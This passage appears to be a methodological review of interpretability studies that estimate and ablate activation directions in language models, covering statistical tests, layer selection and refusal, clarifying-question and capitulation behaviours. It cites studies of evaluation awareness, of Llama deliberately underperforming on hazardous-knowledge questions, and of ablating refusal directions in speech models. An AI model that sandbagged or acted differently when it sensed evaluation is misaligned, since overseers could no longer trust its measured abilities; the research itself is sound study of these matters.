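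If they are right, some of the model×prompt interaction is a real difference between models. A small model would respond more to a framing that changes the format, and a large one to a framing that changes the apparent purpose. Noël counts this as error because it would make any single score per model misleading, but researchers who want to know which cues each model uses would study the interaction.

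The September paper shares an author with the 2025 study and repeats that study's claim that evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size, without citing Noël. Its tables are consistent with the claim, since the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 is 0.12, 0.25 and 0.29 in successively larger Gemma 3 models. But all these values come from one set of contrasting questions. AUROC also jumps between layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it is 0.44 at layer 12, 0.75 at layer 13 and 0.44 at layer 14. Directions at neighbouring layers are usually similar, so an isolated peak like this is weak evidence of a stable representation.

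Noël measured how well directions separate prompts but did not ablate any of them, so the cosine of 0.3749 does not show that ablating two of these directions would have different effects. Braun's steering vectors had cosines as low as 0.07 and still produced similar average effects. A high AUROC also does not guarantee that a direction affects the model's behavior. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding directions of this kind to its activations recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested the model was deployed recovered 83%.

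## Two ablation experiments, one repeated with a second direction

Two other studies from 2026 did ablate their directions. Each estimated a direction as a difference of means in an open model, removed it at every layer and counted how often a behaviour still occurred. Jalal-Kamali repeated the removal with a second direction estimated from new examples, while Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, removed one direction per model.

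### Clarifying questions in Llama

Jalal-Kamali gave 100 everyday requests to Llama-3.3-70B, such as one for help comforting a friend whose father has just died. Llama answered 58 and responded to the other 42 with a clarifying question. A panel of language models classified the responses.

Jalal-Kamali split the prompts into two halves of 50, A and B. Direction A is the difference in mean activation between the half-A prompts that drew a clarifying question and those that did not. The activations come from layer 40, at the last token before Llama's response. Jalal-Kamali removed direction A at all 80 layers while Llama responded to half B, then swapped the halves, estimating direction B from half B and testing it on half A.

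| Direction | Tested on | Clarifying questions, no ablation | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half B | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| B | Half A | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Steering with direction A also worked. Adding it at layer 40, scaled to about the length of a typical activation there, raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting the same amount eliminated them.

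Llama responded to the same prompts with and without the ablation, so the two counts are not independent. McNemar's test deals with this by considering only the prompts whose label changed. If the ablation had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like the toss of a fair coin. Removing direction A stopped the clarifying question on 14 prompts and introduced one on 2. The probability of a split at least that uneven in 16 tosses is

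p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.004

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two heads, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split the other way. Removing direction B stopped the question on 18 prompts and introduced it on none, which gives 2/2¹⁸, or about 0.000008.

This exact version of the test produces false positives less often than its significance level allows. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports its calculated false-positive rates in 9,595 scenarios. At a 5% significance level, the rate never exceeded 3.7%.

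The random direction changed the labels of four prompts in half B and none in half A. A few labels would probably have changed anyway, since 3.7% changed when Jalal-Kamali had the panel judge 216 responses again with identical instructions.

Random directions test only a narrow set of alternatives, as Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) showed in *SteerCheck*. They steered Qwen3-14B with 960 control directions, adjusting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. Ordinary random directions were almost perpendicular to the original direction, and their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.014. Luo and colleagues also built directions as Noël did, by giving each pair's difference a random sign. The cosines of these directions with the original had a standard deviation of 0.58, and their effects rose with the cosine (rank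 correlation 0.94).

Four of the 320 random-sign directions steered the model more strongly than the original direction did, and their cosines with the original were between 0.80 and 0.93. An estimated direction is therefore not necessarily more effective than those nearby. Another estimate at a cosine of about 0.8 could have a weaker or a stronger effect, at least in steering.

### What exchanging the halves shows

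Directions A and B come from separate sets of prompts and have a cosine similarity of 0.82. Removing either one eliminated more than half of the clarifying questions. This is stronger evidence than most ablation studies provide, because it shows that the result does not depend on one particular set of 50 prompts.

With only two estimates, we still know little about how much the effect varies. Direction A reduced the count by 12 (24 percentage points) and direction B by 18 (36 points), but they were tested on different prompts. Direction B may be the better estimate, or the clarifying questions in half A may have been easier to remove. Chance could also explain the gap. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points from the choice of test prompts, and its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 31 points, so the directions could be equally effective or very different.

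Applying both directions to the same new prompts would remove this ambiguity. The original 100 prompts would be unsuitable because each direction would be tested on prompts used to create it.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, kept the test prompts fixed and changed the examples used to find a direction. They studied when Qwen3-4B withholds an answer, for instance because a question is ambiguous. One set had 64 pairs of matched questions, such as when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out and the same question without the year. A second set, built for comparison, took its ambiguous and clear questions from separate sources.

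Itai and colleagues tested both directions on the same questions, and the direction from matched pairs consistently had the larger steering effect. It also had the larger effect on questions about fictional entities and on harmful requests. However, the test questions came from the same matching procedure as the pairs, which may have favoured that direction. They also used only one sample for each method, so sampling error could explain part of any single gap. They generated every response three times, but that measures variation in the model's output, not in the direction.

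Jalal-Kamali concludes from the 9 and 5 clarifying questions that remained after ablation that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it. Some of those questions may remain because of sampling error. The earlier formulas give each estimated direction a cosine of about 0.91 with the population direction, so removing the estimated direction would leave about 18% of the target component in an activation that has no component along the sampling error. A direction estimated from more prompts might remove more of the behaviour.

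The exchange cannot reveal an error that both halves share. The prompts that drew clarifying questions were more ambiguous than the others, and ambiguity is visible in the text. Jalal-Kamali trained a classifier on the activations of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, which had not produced any of the responses. This classifier predicted which prompts would draw a clarifying question from the 70B model with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for a classifier trained on the 70B model's own activations. Directions A and B could therefore represent either ambiguity or an intention to ask. Removing either one would make clarifying questions rarer, so the replicated effect does not distinguish between these interpretations.

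Jalal-Kamali also chose layer 40 after seeing classifier accuracy on all 100 prompts. This probably matters little, because accuracy barely changed from layer 36 to layer 76.

### A less stable direction that classified as well

Jalal-Kamali estimated another direction from each half with ridge regression, which predicts the label from the activation and penalises large weights. The ridge directions separated the test prompts with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91, compared with 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference-of-means directions. But the cosine between the two ridge directions was only 0.29.

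A formula in Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explains how this can happen. Suppose we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another. The weight that ridge regression gives to each component is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

Here c is the component's covariance with the label, v is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the regression divides by the variance alone, so a component that barely varies can get a large weight from a tiny accidental covariance.

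In an invented example, half of 50 prompts are labelled 1 and half 0. One component has a variance of 4 and a true covariance of 0.5 with the label. Another has a variance of 0.01 and no true relationship with the label, but sampling error typically gives it a covariance of about 0.007, positive or negative.

| | Weight on the informative component | Typical weight on the quiet component |
|---|---|---|
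| No penalty | 0.5/4 = 0.125 | ±0.007/0.01 = ±0.7 |
| Penalty with λ/n = 1 | 0.5/5 = 0.1 | ±0.007/1.01 = ±0.007 |

Without the penalty, two samples whose errors have opposite signs give directions with a cosine of −0.94. Both directions can still classify well, because the quiet component contributes only 0.07 to the spread of the scores (its weight times its standard deviation), compared with 0.25 from the informative one. Ablation would fail, however, because removing either direction from an activation that lies along the informative component would leave about 97% of that component.

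As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a label with two values, the covariances are proportional to the difference of means, so ridge regression with a very large penalty gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means. This is consistent with the higher cosine that Jalal-Kamali found for the difference of means.

Emneby and colleagues tested the penalty in Llama-2-7B, using directions for a person's year of birth. They replaced the component along the direction in one person's activation with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to match. With the unpenalised direction, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge direction reduced it to 7.1, but they had chosen its penalty using the same measure. The unpenalised direction predicted birth years best on the examples used to fit it, but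 worse than the ridge direction on new ones.

Testing on new examples does not always reveal the problem. In a toy transformer, the unpenalised directions also predicted better on new examples but had almost no effect on the output. Jalal-Kamali reports no ablation of the ridge directions, so we do not know whether ablating them, given their low cosine, would have affected clarifying questions differently.

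### Abandoning correct answers under pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models with four kinds of objection: plain doubt, claims of expertise, distress, and appeals to what other people think. They estimated each direction using only questions that had produced both a flip to a wrong answer and a case where the model kept its answer.

Before collecting the data, they preregistered a test that a direction had to pass before they would ablate it. The test used leave-one-question-out scoring, in which they set one question aside, estimated the direction from the rest and scored the model's responses to the question they had set aside. They did this for every matched question, pooled the scores and calculated the AUROC. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and also exceeded what shuffled labels produced.

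They shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. This preserves the differences between questions but makes the labels meaningless. The threshold was the average AUROC from the shuffled runs plus two standard deviations.

Their earlier paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), shows why the scoring has to leave questions out. In a pilot with 13 questions, a direction scored 0.81 on the responses used to estimate it, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the estimate. Suppose that the labels mean nothing, so that the difference within question k is pure noise, ε_k. Then the estimated difference is the average noise e, and the score of question k is

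ε_k·e = ‖ε_k‖²/n + (1/n) Σ ε_k·ε_j, summed over the other questions j

The first term is always positive, because the direction is computed partly from question k. It is also large in a wide model, where the squared length adds up over many dimensions. Computing the direction without question k removes this term.

Leave-one-question-out scoring tests whether a direction works on new questions, but it refits the direction on nearly the same data each time. Qwen2.5-7B had 75 matched questions, so any two of its refits share 73 of them. Agreement between those refits would be weak evidence that 75 new questions would give a similar direction.

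Aamir and Bin Adil checked the procedure by using it to distinguish prompts with an objection from prompts without one. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 in every model, and they conclude that a failed capitulation test reflects a real absence. But an added objection is easy to detect, so the check does not show that the procedure would find a subtler direction.

All five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer failed the test. Qwen2.5-7B passed with 0.778, Qwen2.5-14B with 0.720 and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.710. These figures come from each model's best layer, and the shuffled threshold does not correct for choosing the best of about 30 layers, so Llama's margin of 0.010 is fragile. The best layer for Qwen2.5-1.5B also changed, from layer 5 of 28 in the earlier paper to layer 23 in the later one, which used more questions and more varied objections.

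### Labels that change with numerical precision

Before the main experiment, Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model with 32-bit numbers and with two 16-bit formats. They required at least 95% of the labels to agree, but 88.4% agreed for one 16-bit format and 89.6% for the other, so they used 32-bit numbers throughout.

Such changes can matter even when the overall flip rate stays almost the same, because the labels determine which questions are matched and which activations go into each average. Two groups using different precisions would therefore estimate their directions from different samples. The affected responses are probably borderline cases, in which the model's state was almost the same whichever answer it gave. If their labels were effectively swapped in 10% of pairs, the noise ratio would rise by a factor of about 1.6.

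Grading adds further uncertainty. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled the responses. One of the researchers independently graded 200 responses from the two models used in the earlier paper, and those grades matched Haiku's labels 81% of the time.

### What the intervals leave out

Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the directions in three models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose direction had failed the test. They used questions set aside for this purpose and counted only those where the model's first answer was correct both with and without the ablation.

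| Model | AUROC | Test questions | Flip rate without ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

The number of flips in Qwen2.5-7B fell by about a quarter. Both sets of responses used 32-bit numbers, so a difference in precision cannot explain the drop.

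Aamir and Bin Adil calculated the intervals with a bootstrap. They drew questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculated the change in the flip rate. They did this 2,000 times. Resampling whole questions correctly accounts for the similarity between a model's responses to the same question. But every resample uses responses generated with the same direction, so the intervals show only how the result might vary with other test questions.

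*Semantic Apertures* (2026), a study of how vision models recognise structure in images, is unusually explicit about this limit. Its methods section states that the bootstrap does not refit the classifiers, so the intervals are conditional on the fitted ones. McNemar's test has the same limit in Jalal-Kamali's experiment because each p-value concerns the effect of one particular direction on other prompts.

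The interval for Qwen2.5-7B implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the effect also varied between direction estimates with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the combined standard error would be about 2.5 and the interval would reach zero, which would change the conclusion. Nobody has measured this variation for Qwen2.5-7B, so it could be smaller or larger than 1.7 points.

Aamir and Bin Adil did not repeat any of the three ablations with a refitted direction. The Llama experiment, which they describe as an attempt at replication, tests whether the finding holds in another model. It does not establish why the ablation had no effect. The interval rules out a reduction as large as Qwen2.5-7B's for the direction they removed, but that direction may have been a poor estimate. The ablation software also made Llama repeat itself in 13% of responses, whether or not the direction was removed.

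They did not remove a random direction either. Their control was the failed direction in a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it cannot show how Qwen2.5-7B would respond to an unrelated disturbance.

A separate check gives some idea of how much the directions depend on the examples used to compute them. For each of four kinds of objection, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a direction by subtracting the average activation before holds from the average before flips. The cosines between these four directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.35 to 0.49 in Llama-3.1-8B. The least similar pair was therefore in Qwen2.5-7B, the one model with a clear ablation effect.

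The four directions come from different objections and are not matched by question, so these are not split-half cosines. Only 11 flips contributed to the emotional direction in Qwen2.5-7B, and the two lowest cosines both involve that direction. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that all the cosines are positive, which suggests that the directions share something beyond the wording of one objection.

The wording of the objections may still affect the main direction. Each model received each kind of objection once per question, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, plain doubt caused more flips than emotional appeals did. Part of the difference between flips and holds may therefore be the difference between those two kinds of objection, and a new sample with the same design would reproduce that part.

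### Does a better classifier predict a larger effect?

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, measured by AUROC, predicts whether ablating its direction changes behaviour, while statistical significance does not. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B beat its shuffled labels and the one in Llama-3.1-8B only just did, but ablating either had no clear effect. Ablation had a clear effect only for the direction with the highest AUROC.

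The measured effects do not follow that order. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher AUROC than Qwen2.5-1.5B, but its flip rate rose slightly while Qwen's fell. The pattern appears only if we treat both changes as zero. Even if AUROC and ablation effect were unrelated, the model with the highest AUROC would also have the largest reduction in a third of such studies.

It is also a mistake to infer that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that compared a treatment's effects in males and females and found that only 29% of the comparisons tested the difference directly. Treating the models as independent, we can estimate the differences from the published intervals:

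| Comparison | Difference in effect, percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B minus Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.7 | −8.1 to +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B minus Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −11.1 to −1.3 |

There is some evidence that the ablation worked better in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B, even though their separate intervals overlap. There is no good evidence that it worked better in Qwen2.5-7B than in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model whose direction failed the test. The intervals for both comparisons again treat the directions as fixed. A standard deviation of 1.4 points between direction estimates in each model would be enough to make the interval for the Llama comparison also include zero.

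The AUROCs are uncertain too. Aamir and Bin Adil give no intervals for them, but if the shuffled scores averaged about 0.5, the shuffled thresholds imply standard deviations of roughly 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B. The 0.068 gap between the models is then only about one standard error, so their order could easily reverse with another set of questions.

A link between AUROC and ablation effect is still plausible, because sampling error can both lower a direction's AUROC and make its ablation less complete. A low AUROC would then suggest that the direction was poorly estimated, and the model might still use the population direction. A high AUROC would be less informative, since a classifier can be accurate without a stable direction.

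Some directions classify accurately but have little influence on the output. Emneby and colleagues found this with the unpenalised directions they tested, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found it in Qwen3 14B, one of four models it compared on how they represent the broader category a word belongs to. The category was often reasonably easy to recover from the activations, but changing the corresponding directions only weakly affected the model's predictions.

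Aamir and Bin Adil caution against generalising a specific threshold from three models. Qwen2.5-14B would have provided a fourth. Its direction passed the test, so the preregistered plan required an ablation, but they postponed it to stay within their spending limit. They predict that the ablation will have no effect, because the direction's AUROC of 0.720 is close to Llama's. A null result could also mean that the direction is a poor estimate, since it comes from only 61 matched questions.

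## Refusal in speech models: when a layer profile depends on the estimate

An effect can be missed in one model and found in another only because the direction was estimated better in the second. The same can happen between layers of a single model if the direction is harder to estimate at some layers than at others. The layer profile then partly reflects how good the estimate was at each layer.

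### A flat truth that looks like a peak

In a hypothetical model, ablating the population direction at any of three layers would reduce a behaviour by 10 percentage points. Researchers estimate a separate direction at each layer, and the split-half cosines are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the ablation effect is proportional to the share of the target component that the ablation removes. For an activation with no component along the sampling error, that share is the squared cosine between the full-sample estimate and the population direction. The Spearman–Brown correction gives this as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the split-half cosine.

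| Layer | Split-half cosine r | Share removed | Measured effect | Measured effect with four times the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

With the original sample, layer A seems to matter almost three times as much as layer C only because the two layers' estimates differ in quality. Four times as many examples would cut the noise ratio q to a quarter and flatten the profile. If a profile flattens as the sample grows, the original differences between layers may reflect estimation error.

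Dividing each measured effect by the share removed would recover the true 10 points here, but only because the example assumes that the effect is proportional to the share removed. That assumption would fail if the behaviour had a threshold or if the activations had a large component along the sampling error.

Directions are easier to estimate at some layers than at others. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) fitted classifier directions at three layers of a neural network. Variability fell at every layer as the sample grew, but it differed substantially between layers at the same sample size.

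### Choosing the highest point

Researchers often report the layer with the largest effect. If the measurements are noisy, that layer is likely to be one where the noise was favourable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting exaggeration, for systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. Applied to K layers, it becomes

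expected exaggeration = (1 − h) × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured effects across layers, h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and m is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 32 layers, m is about 2.07. If every layer had a true effect of 10 points and the noise had a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the 32 measurements would be about 14.1 on average, which is 4.1 points too high. If the measured effects had the same variance but half of it reflected real differences, the highest measurement would be about 2.1 points too high on average. These figures assume that the noise is independent at each layer. Shared noise gives fewer independent chances of a high value, so the exaggeration is smaller.

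Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this exaggeration for classifiers trained on the layers of six models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer by its test score, rather than on separate validation data, raised the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and 0.191 at most, on scales that run up to 1. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether the chosen layer beat the model's output layer.

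In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found the same problem in an intervention on Mistral-7B, a 32-layer language model. Robbani used activation patching, replacing part of the model's activations for a prompt about one demographic group with those from a prompt about another. The study measured whether the model's survey answers moved towards the second group's real answers. It covered six combinations of attributes, such as race and religion, each with 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair.

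To correct for choosing the best layer, Robbani compared the observed peak with the peaks that chance would produce. If patching had no effect, each pair's average shift would be as likely to be negative as positive. Robbani therefore tried all 4,096 ways of flipping the signs of the 12 averages, applying the same flips at every layer, and recorded the largest test statistic across layers for each.

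For race and political ideology, the statistic peaked at 3.22 at layer 11, out of 32 layers. Compared with the peaks expected by chance, this had a p-value of 0.066. But Robbani had already picked out layer 11 in a different analysis, and if the test is limited to that layer, the p-value is 0.0020.

A large average effect also did not mean that a layer was reliable. For race and religion, the shifts of 0.0030 at layer 7 and 0.0026 at layer 10 failed a version of the correction that treated all 240 questions as independent, while a steadier shift of 0.0010 at layer 1 passed. When Robbani treated the 12 pairs as the independent units, no layer passed for any of the six combinations.

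For ablation studies, the correction would also need to account for noise in the estimated directions. Flipping signs over test items while keeping those directions fixed would leave that noise out. Robbani did not need this step because patching copies activations directly, without estimating a direction.

### Smooth curves

A smooth profile may seem more reliable than an isolated peak because several neighbouring layers agree. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses a block of five adjacent layers by their combined effect, on the grounds that the effect spreads across neighbours. Combining layers does average out noise that is independent at each layer.

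Neighbouring layers share much of their sampling error, however, because the residual stream carries it forward. Suppose that errors in the directions move each measured effect by a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the errors at neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.9. The typical difference between neighbouring points is then only

2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.9 points

Another estimation sample could give an equally smooth curve that peaks at a different layer. Resampling the test items would not reveal this variation.

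### The refusal margin in Qwen2.5-Omni

Foo and Lee measured layer profiles for refusal in models that accept speech. Each model consists of an audio encoder attached to a language model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose language model has 28 layers.

Foo and Lee used 588 pairs of synthetic speech clips in 14 categories of harm. Each pair consisted of a harmful request from a standard safety benchmark and a harmless question on the same subject, such as how incident responders contain malware. They generated the harmless questions from fixed templates, so the harmful and harmless clips also differed in style.

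They measured refusal by the first word of the response. Refusals tend to start with words such as "I" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with words such as "Sure" or "Here". The refusal margin compares the total probabilities of the two lists:

G = log(probability of a refusal opener / probability of a compliance opener)

On harmful clips, G averaged 6.85 before ablation, which corresponds to refusal openers being more than 900 times as likely. G measures only how the response begins, and Foo and Lee warn that a change in G does not always change what the model goes on to write.

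At each layer, they removed that layer's direction from the activation at every token, then rescaled the activation to its original length. They tested each direction on categories of harm left out of its estimate. In one split, they held out four categories together. In the other, they held out one category at a time, for 13 of the 14, and pooled the results.

| Layer | Change in G, four categories set aside (95% interval) | Change in G, one category at a time (95% interval) |
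|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 (−0.12 to −0.09) | −0.12 (−0.14 to −0.11) |
| 14 | −2.51 (−2.64 to −2.39) | −3.29 (−3.40 to −3.19) |
| 16 | −7.10 (−7.28 to −6.93) | −7.53 (−7.67 to −7.38) |
| 17 | −9.19 (−9.38 to −8.99) | not tested |
| 20 | −5.43 (−5.56 to −5.27) | −4.96 (−5.08 to −4.82) |

Removing random directions changed G by no more than 0.02 at any layer. The four layers tested both ways ranked in the same order each time, so the profile's general shape does not depend on one choice of categories. This agreement is weaker evidence than a replication with separate samples, because any two of the 13 directions at a layer share most of their examples.

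The two splits' intervals do not overlap at layers 14, 16 and 20, but they don't account for variation in the directions. The two splits also tested different clips, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the directions and how much from the categories.

### Changing the harmless prompts

Foo and Lee suspected that their directions partly represented the difference between templates and natural requests, so they estimated new directions using naturally worded harmless prompts from XSTest, a set designed to find models that refuse safe requests.

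| Layer | Templated harmless prompts | Natural harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 16 | −7.10 | −1.79 |

The effect at layer 16 fell by three quarters but was still about 60 times as large as the effect at layer 8, so the order of these two layers did not change.

The boundary of what Foo and Lee call the causal band also changed with the natural prompts. They had defined the band as the layers where ablation changes G by at least 3.55, half the original effect at layer 16. With the natural prompts, layer 16 falls outside the band, but a threshold of 0.90, half the new effect, would include it again. The boundary therefore depends on which estimate sets the threshold. They report the new effects only for layers 8 and 16, so it is unknown whether the peak would still be at layer 17 or how far the band would extend.

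The new prompts changed the population the examples came from, so a larger sample of templated questions would not have revealed the problem. The different framings changed the population in the same way for evaluation awareness.

However, the smaller effect may not be a purer measure of harmfulness. Many XSTest prompts are safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. If they make the model lean towards refusal, subtracting their average also removes part of the refusal signal. Tests with two other synthetic voices provide some evidence that they do. Ablation lowered G by 2.86 and 2.93 on safe XSTest prompts, compared with 6.75 and 7.58 on the corresponding unsafe ones.

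A stricter control makes the new effect harder to interpret. Foo and Lee computed eight directions by contrasting harmless prompts with other harmless prompts. Removing these changed G by an average of 0.47 in absolute value, and by 1.89 at most. The new effect of −1.79 falls within that range, while the original −7.10 is far outside it. Foo and Lee had specified this check in advance and describe its outcome as ambiguous.

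Estimating the direction from text instead of speech made little difference to ablation on speech inputs, unlike changing the harmless prompts. Foo and Lee gave the language model the same prompts as text, which kept their style the same, computed a direction at layer 16 and removed it while the model processed speech. The text and speech directions had a cosine of 0.76, an angle of about 40 degrees, yet removing the text direction had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. When the model processed text, removing the speech direction had only 73% of the text direction's effect.

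### Near-perfect decoding at layer 8

At every layer tested, including layer 8, the component along the direction separated harmful from harmless clips almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. But removing the direction at layer 8 had only about a seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16.

A rough calculation suggests that a poor estimate cannot explain this difference. Let s be the length of the true difference between the two groups, divided by the standard deviation within a group along one dimension. If the noise is spread evenly over the model's 3,584 dimensions, n pairs give

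q = 2 × 3,584 / (n s²)

separation along the estimated direction = s / √(1 + q)

The factor of 2 appears because each pair contains the noise of two clips. An AUROC of 0.997 requires a separation of about 3.9 standard deviations. With the 411 pairs that Foo and Lee used to estimate the directions for this test, s is about 5.0 and q is about 0.7. The squared cosine with the population direction is then about 0.6, so a perfect estimate might strengthen the effect at layer 8 from −0.10 to −0.17. The squared cosine would have to be about 0.014 to hide an effect as large as layer 16's. Unevenly spread noise would change these figures, but the gap between 0.6 and 0.014 is very large.

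The small effect doesn't show that the early layers are irrelevant. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, each at its own layer, G fell by 6.01, which was 85% of the effect of layer 16 in the same run. One possible explanation is self-repair, in which later layers restore what an ablation removed at a single earlier layer. But the range includes layer 15, which has a large effect on its own, so removing only the directions at layers 8 to 13 would be a better test.

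In the other four speech models, the largest effects were also at middle or late layers of the language model. Their profiles ranged from a broad plateau in Voxtral to a peak at layer 20 in DeSTA. Audio Flamingo 3 adds little to the comparison of effect sizes because Foo and Lee tested its direction on the same prompts they had used to estimate it.

### Layer sweeps over four training runs

Jiang varied the training run instead of the prompts. The bracket-counting experiment mentioned earlier covered three small models, with four random seeds each. Two were Pythia transformers, and the third, Mamba-130M, updates a running state instead of using attention. Jiang trained a probe at every layer of every model, then removed the direction that the probe used.

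The table compares the layer where the probe was most accurate with the layer where ablation lowered the model's accuracy most. Each drop is a percentage of the model's accuracy above chance, followed by the standard deviation across seeds. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Drop at that layer | Layer with the largest drop | Drop at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
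| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

Jiang concludes that the most readable layer is not the most fragile one in any of these models. The evidence is clear for Mamba, where an approximate 95% interval for the average drop at layer 19 runs from 15 to 78, far above the drop at layer 23. The evidence is weaker for the transformers. With only four seeds, the interval for Pythia-160M at layer 7 runs from about 0 to 60, which includes the drop of 18.6 at layer 11. The interval for Pythia-410M at layer 9 includes zero. Choosing the largest drop from 12 or 24 layers also exaggerates these peaks.

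Each new seed produced both a new model and a new direction, so the standard deviations combine the two sources of variation. Estimating several directions within each trained model would separate them.

### Two rules and a tie

Jiang uses two rules to decide whether a result is interpretable, both with a factor of three. One requires the activations to vary at least three times as much along the probe's direction as along a random one. If they vary less, removing the direction changes them too little for a null result to be informative. The variance along the probe's direction can be this low because Jiang rescales every coordinate to the same variance before fitting the probe. Converting the weights back to the original scale then gives large values to coordinates that barely vary, much as regression without a penalty does.

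Mamba-130M failed this rule on a parity task, which asks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The probe at the last layer was 97.9% accurate, and removing its direction reduced the model's accuracy above chance by only 0.02%. But the activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the near-zero effect does not show whether the model uses parity.

The other rule counts a layer's drop only if it is at least three times the drop from a random direction. This is easy to satisfy because random directions usually cause almost no drop. Pythia-160M's largest drop on the parity task was 60 times the random one, but it was 3.6% with a standard deviation of 6.4% across seeds. Passing the rule therefore does not show that the effect would recur in another run.

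A tie between layers can also look like variation between runs. In a four-layer Mamba model trained on brackets, several layers had a probe accuracy of 1.000, and the software's choice among them depended on the seed. It chose layer 2 for two seeds, where ablation reduced performance by 12% to 14%, and layer 3 for the other two, where ablation had no effect. The four effects average about 6.5%, with a standard deviation of 7.5%, though no run was near that average. Jiang avoids this by choosing the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a point of the best, and by reporting every layer where possible.

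### Why a stable zero can mislead

The effect at layer 8 of the speech model was close to zero with every set of examples, which is good evidence that removing this kind of direction there does little. It does not show whether the model needs the information at that layer.

Because new probes could still recover the information after a single removal, Jiang addressed that question with iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains and continues until no linear probe beats chance or the budget of directions runs out. Removing all of these directions from the running model gave very different results on the parity task:

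| Model | Drop, one direction | Drop, up to 256 directions | Drop, same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.6% | 71% | 2.4% |
| Mamba-130M | 0.02% | 89% | 1.3% |

The first column suggests that these layers hardly matter for parity, while the second suggests that the model depends heavily on what they contain. Another experiment supports the second reading. When Jiang copied the activation at Mamba's second-to-last layer from a run on one input into a run on another, the output recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two inputs.

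Removing a whole subspace has its own problems. Removal was usually incomplete in these models, with only 4 of 16 runs across the two tasks reaching chance before the limit of 256 directions. On the bracket task, removing 256 random directions lowered Pythia's performance by 42%, because they make up a third of the layer's 768 dimensions. Information can also survive in a form that linear probes miss. Finally, the subspace is an estimate, and Pythia's results on parity had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across seeds.

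A null result in one small Mamba model is more informative. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe predicted parity with only 51.4% accuracy, near the 50% chance level, yet the model still solved the task. This is evidence that the model did not need a linearly readable copy of the answer at that layer.

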